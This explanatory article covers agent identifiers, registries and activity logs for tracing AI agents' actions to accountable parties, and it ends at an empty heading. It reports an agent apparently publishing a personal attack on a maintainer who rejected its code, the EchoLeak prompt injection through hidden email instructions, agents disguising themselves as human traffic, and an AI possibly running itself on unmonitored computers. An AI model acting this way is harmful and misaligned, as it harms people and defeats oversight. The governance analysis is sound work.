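# Agent identifiers and activity logs in the governance of AI agents

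## What are agent identifiers and activity logs, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems with limited supervision. While a chatbot only drafts an email, an agent with access to the mailbox and calendar can also send it, read the reply and book the meeting without anyone having to check the steps in between. Policy researchers, standards bodies and some governments propose giving such agents identifiers and keeping logs of what they do. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows an agent is acting and may help trace the person or company responsible for it. An activity log is an automatic record of what the agent received and decided, which tools it called, and what it did. The EU AI Act already requires logs for some high-risk AI systems, such as those used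 in recruitment, but it does not require agent identifiers.

### Agents, instances and subagents

Most current agents are built around a language model. Other software passes the model instructions, stores its memory and carries out the actions it selects, such as a web search or a payment. One product may run as thousands of copies at once. Each running copy is an agent instance, with its own user, history, memory and tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the numbered processes on a computer, several of which can come from the same program.

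Copies of one product can behave very differently because their users give them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes identifiers for single instances as well as information about the product. It compares these identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, which let a regulator find the maintenance and incident history of a particular Boeing 747. Existing labels are coarser. A user account separates one person's activity from another's, but not the activity of several agents that one person may be running. An access token for a hotel-booking service identifies its holder only to that service. An agent can include its product name in every request, but an impostor can copy the name.

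Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, often only for part of a task. The agent that received the original task is the lead agent. Splitting the work can be faster or cheaper, and a subagent may be another copy of the lead agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the model Kimi K2.5, whose developer says it can direct up to 100 subagents on a complex task.

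### Who stands behind an agent

In a hypothetical case, an employer in the EU uses company A's recruitment agent to fill a post. This lead agent starts one subagent to read the CVs, another to rank the candidates and a third to book the interviews. It also calls company B's reference-checking agent, which runs on company C's model. One candidate is wrongly rejected and asks who did what.

| Party | What it does | In the recruitment case |
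|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying model | Company C, for the reference-checking agent |
| Provider | Develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Company A for the recruitment agent, company B for the reference-checking agent |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity | The employer |
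| User | Gives the agent its instructions | A member of the employer's staff |
| Compute provider | Supplies the hardware on which the agent runs | One or more cloud companies |
| Tool or service provider | Runs the outside systems on which the agent acts | The company behind the interview calendar |

The employer is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The candidate is a counterparty, as is any service or other agent that deals with the recruitment agent. The accountable party is the legal person who must answer for an agent's actions, and the table does not show who that is.

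"Provider" and "deployer" have their EU AI Act meanings here, but much of the research literature uses "deployer" differently. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean the company that runs the system and serves it to users. In the recruitment case, that would more likely be company A than the employer.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both trains models and sells agents that run on them. But often different companies fill them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely deployed agents, found that nearly all relied on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Many companies that sell agents therefore buy access to another company's model.

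### What an outside party cannot see

The candidate who received the rejection email may not know that an agent was involved. Most of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* did not disclose by default, to their users or to third parties, that they were AI.

Someone who suspects an agent still has to find out whose it was, and different companies hold the evidence for that. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the split. The affected party sees the messages or the web traffic, but nothing in them identifies a model company, a session or an account. The model company logs every call to its model alongside the customer account, but it does not see what the agent then did in the world. If a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods a retailer's servers, the retailer can describe the flood exactly, but the model company still has no efficient way to find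 the responsible session among all those running at the time. Something similar happened in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators traced the breach to OpenAI's agents only once the two companies' separate inquiries had converged.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers are also hard to trace, and that investigators can handle single incidents by ordinary means such as platform records, payment trails and court orders. They argue that the problem is volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several companies, and agents may produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect and doesn't include a count of agent incidents that nobody could trace. They cite the growing backlog of software vulnerability reports at the US standards agency NIST, and a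 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026.

The injured party also usually has no right to inspect the machines that store the agent's instructions and whatever it read while working. The candidate therefore cannot tell whether the employer asked for a ranking that put her last or the ranking subagent misread her CV.

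### Whose agent was it, and what did it do?

An investigator uses an identifier to find out whose agent acted, and a log to find out what the agent did.

In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues distinguish identifiers that only mark an output as coming from some agent from those that point to a particular agent. With the first kind, the candidate would learn only that software was involved. The second kind becomes useful for accountability when someone has checked the identity of a person or company and linked it to the agent, which Chan and colleagues, writing on agent infrastructure, call identity binding. The identity need not be public. A number plate means little to a passer-by, but the authorities can use it to look up the car's registered keeper, and an agent identifier could work the same way. It can also help while the harm is still happening, because it gives people someone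 to contact who can switch the agent off.

Logs without identifiers are hard for outsiders to use. Companies A, B and C might all keep excellent records of the candidate's application, but she has never heard of B or C, so she does not know to ask them. Even if she wrote to company C, its staff would have to find the few model calls about her references among those of all its customers.

A case from February 2026 illustrates the reverse problem. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and a long personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes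 that the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and described supervising the agent very loosely, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity.

Shambaugh had no activity log beyond the agent's visible actions on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, so he could only estimate how the attack came about. He gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. The operator published the file that set the agent's personality, but nobody outside could verify it. A confirmed name would have given Shambaugh someone to pursue, but it would not have told him which of the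 three versions was true. To find out, he would have needed the messages between operator and agent in a tamper-evident log, which lets a reader detect later changes or deletions. With an ordinary log on the operator's own machine, he would have had to trust that the operator had not altered it.

The identifier also has to appear inside the log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work across organisational boundaries, recommends recording actions against persistent identifiers that are fine-grained enough to tell apart otherwise identical instances and subagents. In the recruitment case, if company A's log identifies the lead agent and all three subagents only as "recruitment agent", nobody can tell from it whether the candidate dropped out when one subagent read her CV or when another ranked it.

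### From visibility to traceable identity

The current proposals largely go back to January 2024, when Chan and colleagues published the visibility paper. They defined visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and they grouped three measures under the term: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's behaviour as it happens, so that someone can stop a suspicious payment before it goes through. Unlike logging, it does not require anyone to store a record.

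Much of the paper concerns what governments and the public need to know about agents in general. One example is a hiring agent that screens CVs, conducts interviews and makes hiring decisions over a long period. Bias in such an agent could become entrenched before anyone noticed, and might be visible only when someone compared many companies. Logs deleted after a few days would not help detect it. The paper presents a range of options but does not call for their immediate use, because a record of what an agent did is often also a record of what its user did, and governments or companies could exploit it for surveillance. In a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan adds that people who run agents on their own hardware may not adopt these measures, and that information reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

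Later work narrowed the focus to the link between an action and a responsible person. In June 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for single instances, but recommended only limited experiments and thought that services should still admit agents without one. The 2025 infrastructure paper covered both identifiers and the binding of agents to legal identities. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said that investigators need to determine which system caused a harm and under whose authority it was acting. It described the technical frameworks for this as early-stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

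The tone in 2026 is more urgent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in August after a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies, argue that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse, and that an agent's actions should be traceable to a registered record of its principal. They would make the requirement stricter as the stakes rise, much as a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The engineering is unfinished, and Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan asks the more basic question of why anyone wants to identify agents, and what that implies for the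 people they act for.

### Tracing is not the same as blame

Tracing an action to someone does not settle whether that person is at fault. Arbel and colleagues make this point with a story set in 2030. A household asks its AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network. The assistants and the outside service all say they stayed within their remit, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. Courts must work out which AI did what, and which human was behind it, before they can hold anyone liable, and they may still find that nobody is.

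Several parties may also share responsibility. Chan and colleagues give the example of an employee who uses an agent, a manager who reviews its actions and the corporation that employs them. They think linking the agent to a legal person is useful even if that person is not fully responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats assigning accountability as a separate task from identification. It suggests attaching accountability to agreed roles beforehand, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

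More radically, Arbel and colleagues believe that holding humans to account will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little oversight, and that the law should be able to penalize AI-run legal entities directly. Hadfield and colleagues are unconvinced that this is necessary, since existing tort, property and company law might suffice, and they worry that humans would shift their own liability onto the agent.

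The recruitment case is difficult even if the logs are complete and every identifier can be traced. Suppose the logs show that company B's agent confused the candidate with someone of the same name, that company A's ranking subagent gave the bad reference heavy weight, and that the employer had told the lead agent to send rejections without a human check. The candidate would then know who did what, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether company A, company B or the employer must answer for it.

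## What would an agent identifier contain, and how would it lead to an accountable party?

Alan Chan and several groups of co-authors published three designs for agent identifiers between January 2024 and January 2025, and a workshop added a fourth in August 2026. In all four, the identifier is a short label, and most of the useful information is in a linked document or database. The earlier designs deal mainly with the agent, while the later ones deal more with the legal person behind it and with who may learn that person's name.

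### Labels and agent cards

In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues write that a designer must decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it and how specific it is. The format depends on the output. An image could carry a watermark, though a determined user may be able to remove it. A request to a website could carry an extra line in its header, the technical information sent with every web request. Some outputs matter more than others, so a purchase probably needs an identifier, while a request for computing power might need one only above a certain size. When an agent makes a payment, the bank, the payee or both might see the identifier.

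Further information would go on an "agent card". The card could describe the underlying system, such as its safety test results and past incidents, and the particular instance, such as its goal, its tools and whether a user or another agent started it. It could also name the people and companies involved. A regulator who heard that an agent was running financial scams could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. A fuller card would make this easier, but it would take more work to compile and reveal more about the user, so Chan and colleagues suggest asking for more detail when the activity is riskier.

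### An identifier for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues divide an ID into a unique string of characters and "attributes", meaning any information about the instance the string identifies. The string could have two parts, one shared by every copy of a system and one unique to the instance. Company A's recruitment agent would then show the same first part at every employer and a different second part for each running copy. If company A switched to a new model, the first part should change, since the agent might behave differently.

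The boundary between one instance and another is not always obvious. For a chatbot, the paper treats an instance as roughly one chat session. A session that the user closes and later reopens would keep its identifier, because its past incidents still matter. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch would get its own identifier with a link to the original. The paper suggests three attributes: the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and links between each instance and any that it started or that started it.

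Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which identifiers would add to what existing access tokens can do. An agent malfunctions and starts spamming several discussion forums. One forum can revoke the agent's token, but the agent carries on elsewhere. If the agent showed the same identifier everywhere, the company running it would receive several complaints about one instance and could switch that instance off. They claim only a modest benefit in another scenario, which involves scam phone calls. Police could already trace the calls through internet providers, so identifiers might only save them time.

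### Binding an agent to a legal person

The rejected candidate could not work out whom to sue from an instance identifier alone. To address this, the 2025 infrastructure paper by Chan and colleagues proposes identity binding, a verified link between an agent and a legal person. The link can apply to the whole agent, one instance of it or its actions.

Some services can already link an agent to an accountable party. A bank checks its customers' identities, so it can attribute whatever an agent does through an account to the account holder. Many websites, however, identify their users only by a pseudonym, and the paper found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other. An identifier could also link an agent to a party other than its user, such as an insurance company that has agreed to cover the agent's actions.

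If an agent's messages carried the name of the person accountable for it, every recipient would see the name, and anyone passing the messages on could remove it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name instead and reveal it when there is good reason, much as internet providers hand over customer details in criminal investigations. They leave open who could ask for the name and on what conditions. They also don't settle which actions need to be linked to a person, since linking every mouse click is probably infeasible.

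### The August 2026 workshop design

Hadfield and colleagues report on a workshop that developed a fuller design for this intermediary. Under that design, an agent must first register with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal.

The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pseudonymous" means that the label does not contain the principal's name. In digital identity standards, "pairwise" normally means that the holder shows a different label to each party it deals with, so that those parties cannot discover from their records that they share a customer. If the workshop design follows that usage, the interview calendar and company B would see different labels for the employer's agent, and only the registry could link them. This protects privacy but partly defeats the purpose of the identifiers proposed in *IDs for AI Systems*, because two forums spammed by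 the same agent could no longer discover this by comparing labels. Both would have to complain to the registry.

The registry also holds an "agent profile", which the agent registers in advance. The details would vary by industry, but Hadfield and colleagues want four kinds of content to become standard:

- An "agent bill of materials" lists what the agent consists of, including its underlying models, the tests that someone has run on them and the agent's provider. Here it would name company A.
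- The profile names the principal, here the employer.
- The authorisation states what the agent may do and who approved it. It might allow the agent to rank candidates but not to reject them.
- Additional fields depend on the setting. One might describe the agent's aim, such as filling a particular post.

A counterparty can ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or query particular parts of the profile, depending on what it needs. The interview calendar might not check identity, while company B might want proof of authorisation before releasing references about a named person. A bank could ask for the principal's name before a large transfer.

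A neutral third party could hold sensitive information in escrow, including the link between the identifier and the principal. It would release some or all of this information only through due process of law, after the agent had caused harm. The candidate already knows who the employer is, but this step could give her the name of company A, which she has never heard of. However, she may need the information to show that the agent harmed her, and the article does not explain how much she would have to prove first. It also does not address cases where the registry and the injured person are in different countries.

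### What an identifier can trace at each level

An identifier can refer to a model, a product, one customer's deployment of that product or a single running instance.

| Level | In the recruitment case | Where it can lead | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Company C's model | The company that trained the model | Which of the products built on the model was involved |
| Product | Company A's recruitment agent | The provider | Which employer was using it |
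| Deployment | The recruitment agent as this employer has set it up | The employer, if someone has checked and recorded its identity | Which running copy or subagent made the mistake |
| Instance | The copy that ranked this candidate | One particular run and the log entries about it | Who must answer for it, unless a registry links it to a legal person |

The finest level of identifier is therefore not always the most useful. The candidate needs a deployment identifier bound to the employer in order to know whom to sue, while an investigator needs the instance identifier to find out what went wrong.

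*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws similar distinctions and points out a weakness at each level. A model's published documentation describes the model but does not prove that a given product runs on that model. A configured agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, for example when an attacker inserts new instructions into something the agent reads. A certificate for a running process shows which process is sending a message, but not what the process will do next. Flanagan adds that a service that knows which software is making a request still has little basis for deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

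Today, agents can mostly be identified only by product, if at all. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. A website can use the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but would still need OpenAI's help to find the user. Identification is often even less specific inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, no one can tell from the key which of them acted.

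### How a counterparty checks an identifier

Anyone can put a label on a request, so a counterparty needs a way to tell a genuine identifier from a false one. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, describes three attacks. An attacker might alter an identifier on its way to the counterparty, invent one and claim that a trusted company issued it, or copy a genuine one onto another agent.

The encrypted connections that most websites already use prevent an identifier from being altered in transit. A digital signature exposes invented identifiers. The issuer signs the identifier with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the issuer publishes. Copying is harder to stop, because a copied identifier still has a valid signature. One remedy is to make the agent prove, with every request, that it holds its own private key. As Otsuka and colleagues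 explain, the agent signs details such as the time and address of the request, so someone who intercepts the message cannot reuse the signature for a different request.

A signature shows who issued the identifier, but not necessarily whether the identifier is still valid or who is accountable for it. To find out, the counterparty has to look up the identifier in the registry. Under the workshop design, the counterparty could stop after confirming that the identifier exists.

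Neither check shows that the information behind the identifier is true. Google's A2A, a protocol that lets agents find and call each other, has each agent publish a card with its name, address and skills. The operator can sign the card, but according to Otsuka and colleagues no outside party vouches for it, so a dishonest operator can publish false information. Honest issuers also make mistakes. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

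### Who would run the registries

The workshop participants had third-party registries in mind and saw no need for a new government body. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federated system in which several registries would work together and hardware would anchor each agent's identity. It is an experimental draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, a company with an interest in the outcome.

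Each organisation could also keep a registry of its own agents, as Singapore's cybersecurity agency already asks in its guidance. That would help company A keep track of its agents, but the candidate would have to know about company A before she could ask it anything. A public registry modelled on company registers would be easier for her to use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one version, in which each record links an agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority.

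Whoever runs the registry has to check what people submit, and private certifiers have a mixed record. In their infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified, and the same could happen with agents if registries competed for paying customers by checking less. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and publishing information about how they work.

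### Why companies would join

Hadfield and colleagues think adoption could begin voluntarily, using existing and proposed standards. There are some commercial reasons to expect this. A customer may prefer an agent with a known company behind it, just as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when a ride-hailing service has checked the driver's identity. Platforms also want to stop people from hiding behind many accounts. In their infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and setting up fake accounts to stream it.

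So far, few agents voluntarily identify themselves. Only 7 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and 6 deliberately imitated ordinary human web traffic. Some companies have good reason not to identify their agents. Flanagan points out that an agent which compares prices and buys without ever seeing an advertisement threatens some services' business models. Those services might use identifiers to block such agents, in which case the agents' providers would be better off without identifiers.

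Banks and platforms could change this by making identification a condition of access. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services could slow down unidentified agents, or let identified ones skip the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Chan and colleagues take encouragement from HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without a central enforcer. This was partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it and partly because a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, issued free certificates automatically. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a basic HTTPS certificate shows that someone controls a web address, which a computer can check in seconds. Checking that a company exists and has accepted responsibility for an agent takes longer and costs more.

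Governments could create stronger legal incentives by requiring financial institutions to obtain identifiers from agents that make large transactions, or by rewarding those who register. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that courts could take compliance into account when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Werbach's proposal for two tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. These protections would encourage companies to register, but if the protections were too generous, the people whom agents harm would bear the losses.

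### Agents that carry no identifier

The most obvious objection is that a scammer will not register an agent and an ownerless agent has nobody to register it. Hadfield and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that an AI system without a human principal might try to run itself on poorly monitored computers.

Supporters reply that agents need other people's services to do much, and that these services can refuse or limit agents without identifiers. This is convincing where a few providers control access and already check their customers. An agent cannot open a bank account by itself, so a scammer might still use one to write emails but would find it harder to collect the money. Hadfield and colleagues would also ask for more information from agents that rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

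The reply is weaker on the open web, where a service may not know that its visitor is an agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that many browsing agents run inside an ordinary browser, so websites cannot tell them from people by their network address or browser label. Some can also solve the puzzles intended to stop them. Web Bot Auth, a new scheme in which bots sign part of their requests, does not help websites recognize agents that choose not to sign.

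*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) suggests that services may still be able to detect agents that don't identify themselves. It compared six web agents and found that they imitated human browsing increasingly well but could still be detected from their request headers. Some header lines contradicted each other, and the order of the lines varied, whereas a person's browser keeps to a fixed order. Services could use such clues to slow down suspected agents until they identify themselves. However, developers can correct these slips once they know about them, and the clues help to identify the agent product but not the person using it.

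Services could instead ask every visitor to prove they are human before a high-risk action. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues warn that agents might forge or steal identity documents, and the checks would burden people who have never used an agent. Asking all software for identifiers would not work either, because services often deal with both agents and ordinary programs, and ordinary programs do not have identifiers.

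Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents refused access to the banking system could turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and do not let anyone reverse a payment. Some harms also need very little access. The agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer used a GitHub account and a blog, so a rule for banks would not have affected it. Access conditions can limit what an unidentified agent can do, especially with money, but they do not help a victim find its owner.

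### Stolen identifiers and nominal owners

An identifier that points to the wrong person can be worse than no identifier. If an attacker's agent uses someone else's identifier, investigators may accuse an innocent person who lacks the money or expertise to show that the system failed. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore advises against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence, and Chan and colleagues want everyone who can see an identifier to be told if it has been compromised.

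Signing each request protects against a thief who copies messages, but not against one who also steals the private key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) notes that holding the right key proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its code is unchanged. It proposes a biometric check on the operator and a cryptographic proof that the agent is running its registered program, and it reports a working prototype. These checks should expose an attacker who swaps in different code. They may not help if a malicious CV persuades company A's agent to leak other candidates' details, because the agent would still be running its registered program for its real owner.

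An identifier may also name a real owner who is of little use for accountability. A scammer could register an agent through an empty company or pay a stranger for the use of their name. Chan and colleagues think the risk to their reputation might deter some people from lending an ID. They are less hopeful about cases where someone uses an ID to buy something and then gives it to someone else, as when adults buy alcohol for minors, because this is hard to track or prevent. A registry's check that a company exists doesn't show whether the company controls the agent or could pay for any damage. The bond in Werbach's proposal could help pay for damage if the money were set aside in advance.

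### The power of registries and gatekeepers

A registry that issues identifiers can also refuse or withdraw them. If banks, shops and booking sites all required an identifier, withdrawing it would stop an agent from doing business, even if no court had found any wrongdoing. A platform that sold its own agent while setting the entry conditions for others would have an obvious incentive to favour its own.

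In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues also worry about users. If useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies even if they kept excessive logs or handled the user's language badly. Anyone running an agent at home could be excluded altogether. They suggest creating a free issuer like Let's Encrypt and limiting the number of services that require identifiers, starting with high-risk ones such as laboratories that handle pathogens. Unidentified agents could then still take part in most everyday dealings, but some of the harm they do would be untraceable.

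Agent identifiers can also reduce privacy, because an agent's requests can reveal what its user is trying to do. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Pairwise identifiers would make it harder for services to connect these details, but a registry queried about every transaction could still connect them.

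## What would an activity log have to record, and who would keep it?

An investigator would need the recruitment agent's log to find out why the agent ranked the rejected candidate last. Proposals for logs differ mainly in how much the logs would record. Investigators can answer more questions with a fuller log, but it also exposes more about the user, the other candidates and the companies involved.

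### From a bare trace to a full transcript

The least intrusive log records only that an agent acted, and when. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that a log could contain brief summaries, or only actions that are significant enough. The recruitment agent's log might have one line for each rejection email. The candidate could then confirm that an agent had handled her application, but little else.

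A record of tool calls also shows which outside systems the agent used, what it sent them and what they returned. It would show that the recruitment agent asked company B for a reference and received a bad one. The details of each call matter, because an entry that reads "email sent" would not help anyone discover that a rejection had gone to the wrong person. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists the requested action among its minimum log fields, but not details such as the recipient of an email.

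Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want companies to store complete inputs and outputs by default. These include the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompts, the documents and web pages the agent read, the model's written reasoning and its final actions. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described the flaw, but outsiders could not tell from them why the assistant obeyed the email. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that planted instructions may exist only while the agent is running. Someone therefore has to save the agent's context (everything the model could read at the time) before it disappears.

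Other fields reveal less about the user but affect how an investigator interprets the rest. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for coding agents that records both the model the agent requested and the exact version that answered. It can also include fingerprints of the policy documents that applied. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software development tools, and report no results from using the format.

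A log also needs to show what the agent had permission to do. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an unfinished draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes separate records for what the user asked, what the agent did, what authority it passed to other agents, and how its permissions changed. An investigator could replay the permission changes in sequence to establish what the ranking subagent was allowed to do when it ranked the candidate.

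An approval field should also state who recorded the approval and exactly what it covered. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. Under the firm's policy, someone must approve each email with an attachment in advance through a separate authorisation server, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that the user had clicked to confirm, but the server held no approval. The chat record shows only that the agent's own interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account.

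### One log entry for the ranking step

The invented entry below combines fields from these proposals. It records the moment when company A's ranking subagent put the candidate last.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 412; 12 November 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | When did this happen, and in what order? |
| Task | Vacancy 2291 | Which other entries belong to the same job? |
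| Preceding event | Entry 398, in which the lead agent assigned the ranking | What led to this step? |
| Agent instance | Ranking subagent 7c41 of company A's recruitment agent, version 5.2 | Which running copy acted? |
| Started by | Lead agent 2b09 | Which agent gave it the task? |
| Principal | The employer, through staff account 118 | On whose behalf did it act? |
| Model | Requested: R4. Used: R4, build of 3 November | Which model produced the ranking? |
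| Instructions and policy | Company A's instructions, version 12; the employer's hiring policy, version 3 | Which rules applied? |
| Inputs | Fingerprints of 40 CV summaries and 40 references, with the texts in separate storage | What did the subagent read? |
| Tool call and result | Write ranking to applicant database; succeeded | What did it do to outside systems? |
| Output | Candidate 0831 ranked 40th of 40 | What did it decide? |
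| Stated reasoning | Reference reports dismissal for misconduct; heavy weight given | How did the model explain the decision? |
| Authority | Grant 77: may rank candidates for this vacancy, may not reject them; expires 30 November | Did it have permission? |
| Human approval | None required for ranking; none given | Did a person check? |
| Integrity data | Fingerprints of entries 411 and 412; signature of company A's logging service | Has anyone changed the entry since? |

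An investigator could see from this entry that the model's stated reason for putting the candidate last was the reference, not the CV. The entry would not show whether the reference was about her. If company B's agent had confused her with someone of the same name, company A's log would accurately record a false input, and the investigator would need company B's log too. The rejection email would have its own entry, with its own authority and approval fields.

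### Who could keep the log

Each party sees a different part of what the agent does.

| Possible keeper | What it can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| User or deployer (the employer) | Its own instructions and approvals, and the accounts it opened to the agent | It may see little of what happens inside company A's system |
| Company that runs the agent (company A) | The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls | It may be the party under investigation |
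| Model developer | Each request to the model and each reply | It does not see what the agent then did |
| Cloud company | How much computing power the agent uses | To learn more, it would have to monitor its customers closely |
| Tool provider (the interview calendar) | The requests it received and their effects | It sees only its own service |
| Neutral third party | Whatever the others send | It may not notice what they leave out |

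Chan and colleagues concentrate on the company that runs the agent, because the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through that company's systems. They add that tool providers can often see their tools' effects better and have their own reasons to keep records, such as preventing abuse. Some information may be available only from the user. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that companies deploying a system may be unable to monitor the context users supply.

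In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, the user, the agent and each outside service record their own part of a task under a shared identifier, and a separate auditing service stores the records. The interview calendar would record the request it received, so an investigator could compare this with the agent's version. The design fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude, and matching records across companies is also difficult. Dividing the work still makes sense, because Company A is best placed to keep the detailed log and someone outside its control could keep a smaller record to check it against.

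### Agents on personal hardware

This division of labour depends on a company running the agent. If someone runs the agent software at home but uses a commercial model, the model developer still has a record of the calls to its model. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer, spread these calls across several companies. If the model is also a downloaded copy, the only records are on the owner's machine and with the services the agent contacts.

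Chan and colleagues suggest two other ways to get logs kept in such decentralised deployments. A cloud company could notice a customer running agents on a large scale and ask for proof that the customer keeps logs. Banks and other services could make logging a condition of access, as they could with identifiers. Neither would do much about a single agent on a laptop that uses ordinary websites. The cloud option would also seriously harm privacy, since a handful of companies dominate the market and monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

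Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own machines. Zhang built PunkGo, a trusted program that checks an agent's actions against its permissions, logs them, and can hold risky ones until a person approves them. It typically handles an action in under 1.3 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

PunkGo is designed to stop an agent from editing its own history, but it does not protect outsiders from an owner who alters the log, because anyone with full control of the computer can stop the program and rebuild the log. Zhang leaves to future work defences against this, such as secure hardware and copies of the log's fingerprint held elsewhere. The Matplotlib maintainer would therefore have gained little from such a log, even if the agent's operator had installed the program.

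### Why a company's own log is weak evidence

Suppose company A produces entry 412 in a dispute with the candidate. Company A wrote and stored the entry, and may lose money depending on what it contains. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum by the developer of a logging tool, argues that a record becomes evidence when a stranger can check it without trusting the company, and that making a log longer or more detailed is not enough. This standard is reasonable for entries that help company A, but it may be too strict for entries that damage its case, which would be fairly credible without such a check.

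In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how far outsiders can check such records. They audited 16 frameworks for building agents, and in every one, only the software running the agent wrote the record. This can cause errors even when everyone is honest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, refused replies were missing from the records for this reason or one other, and nothing in the records showed a gap.

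Careful reading did not help much in spotting altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered versions. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the genuine ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones.

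### Making changes detectable

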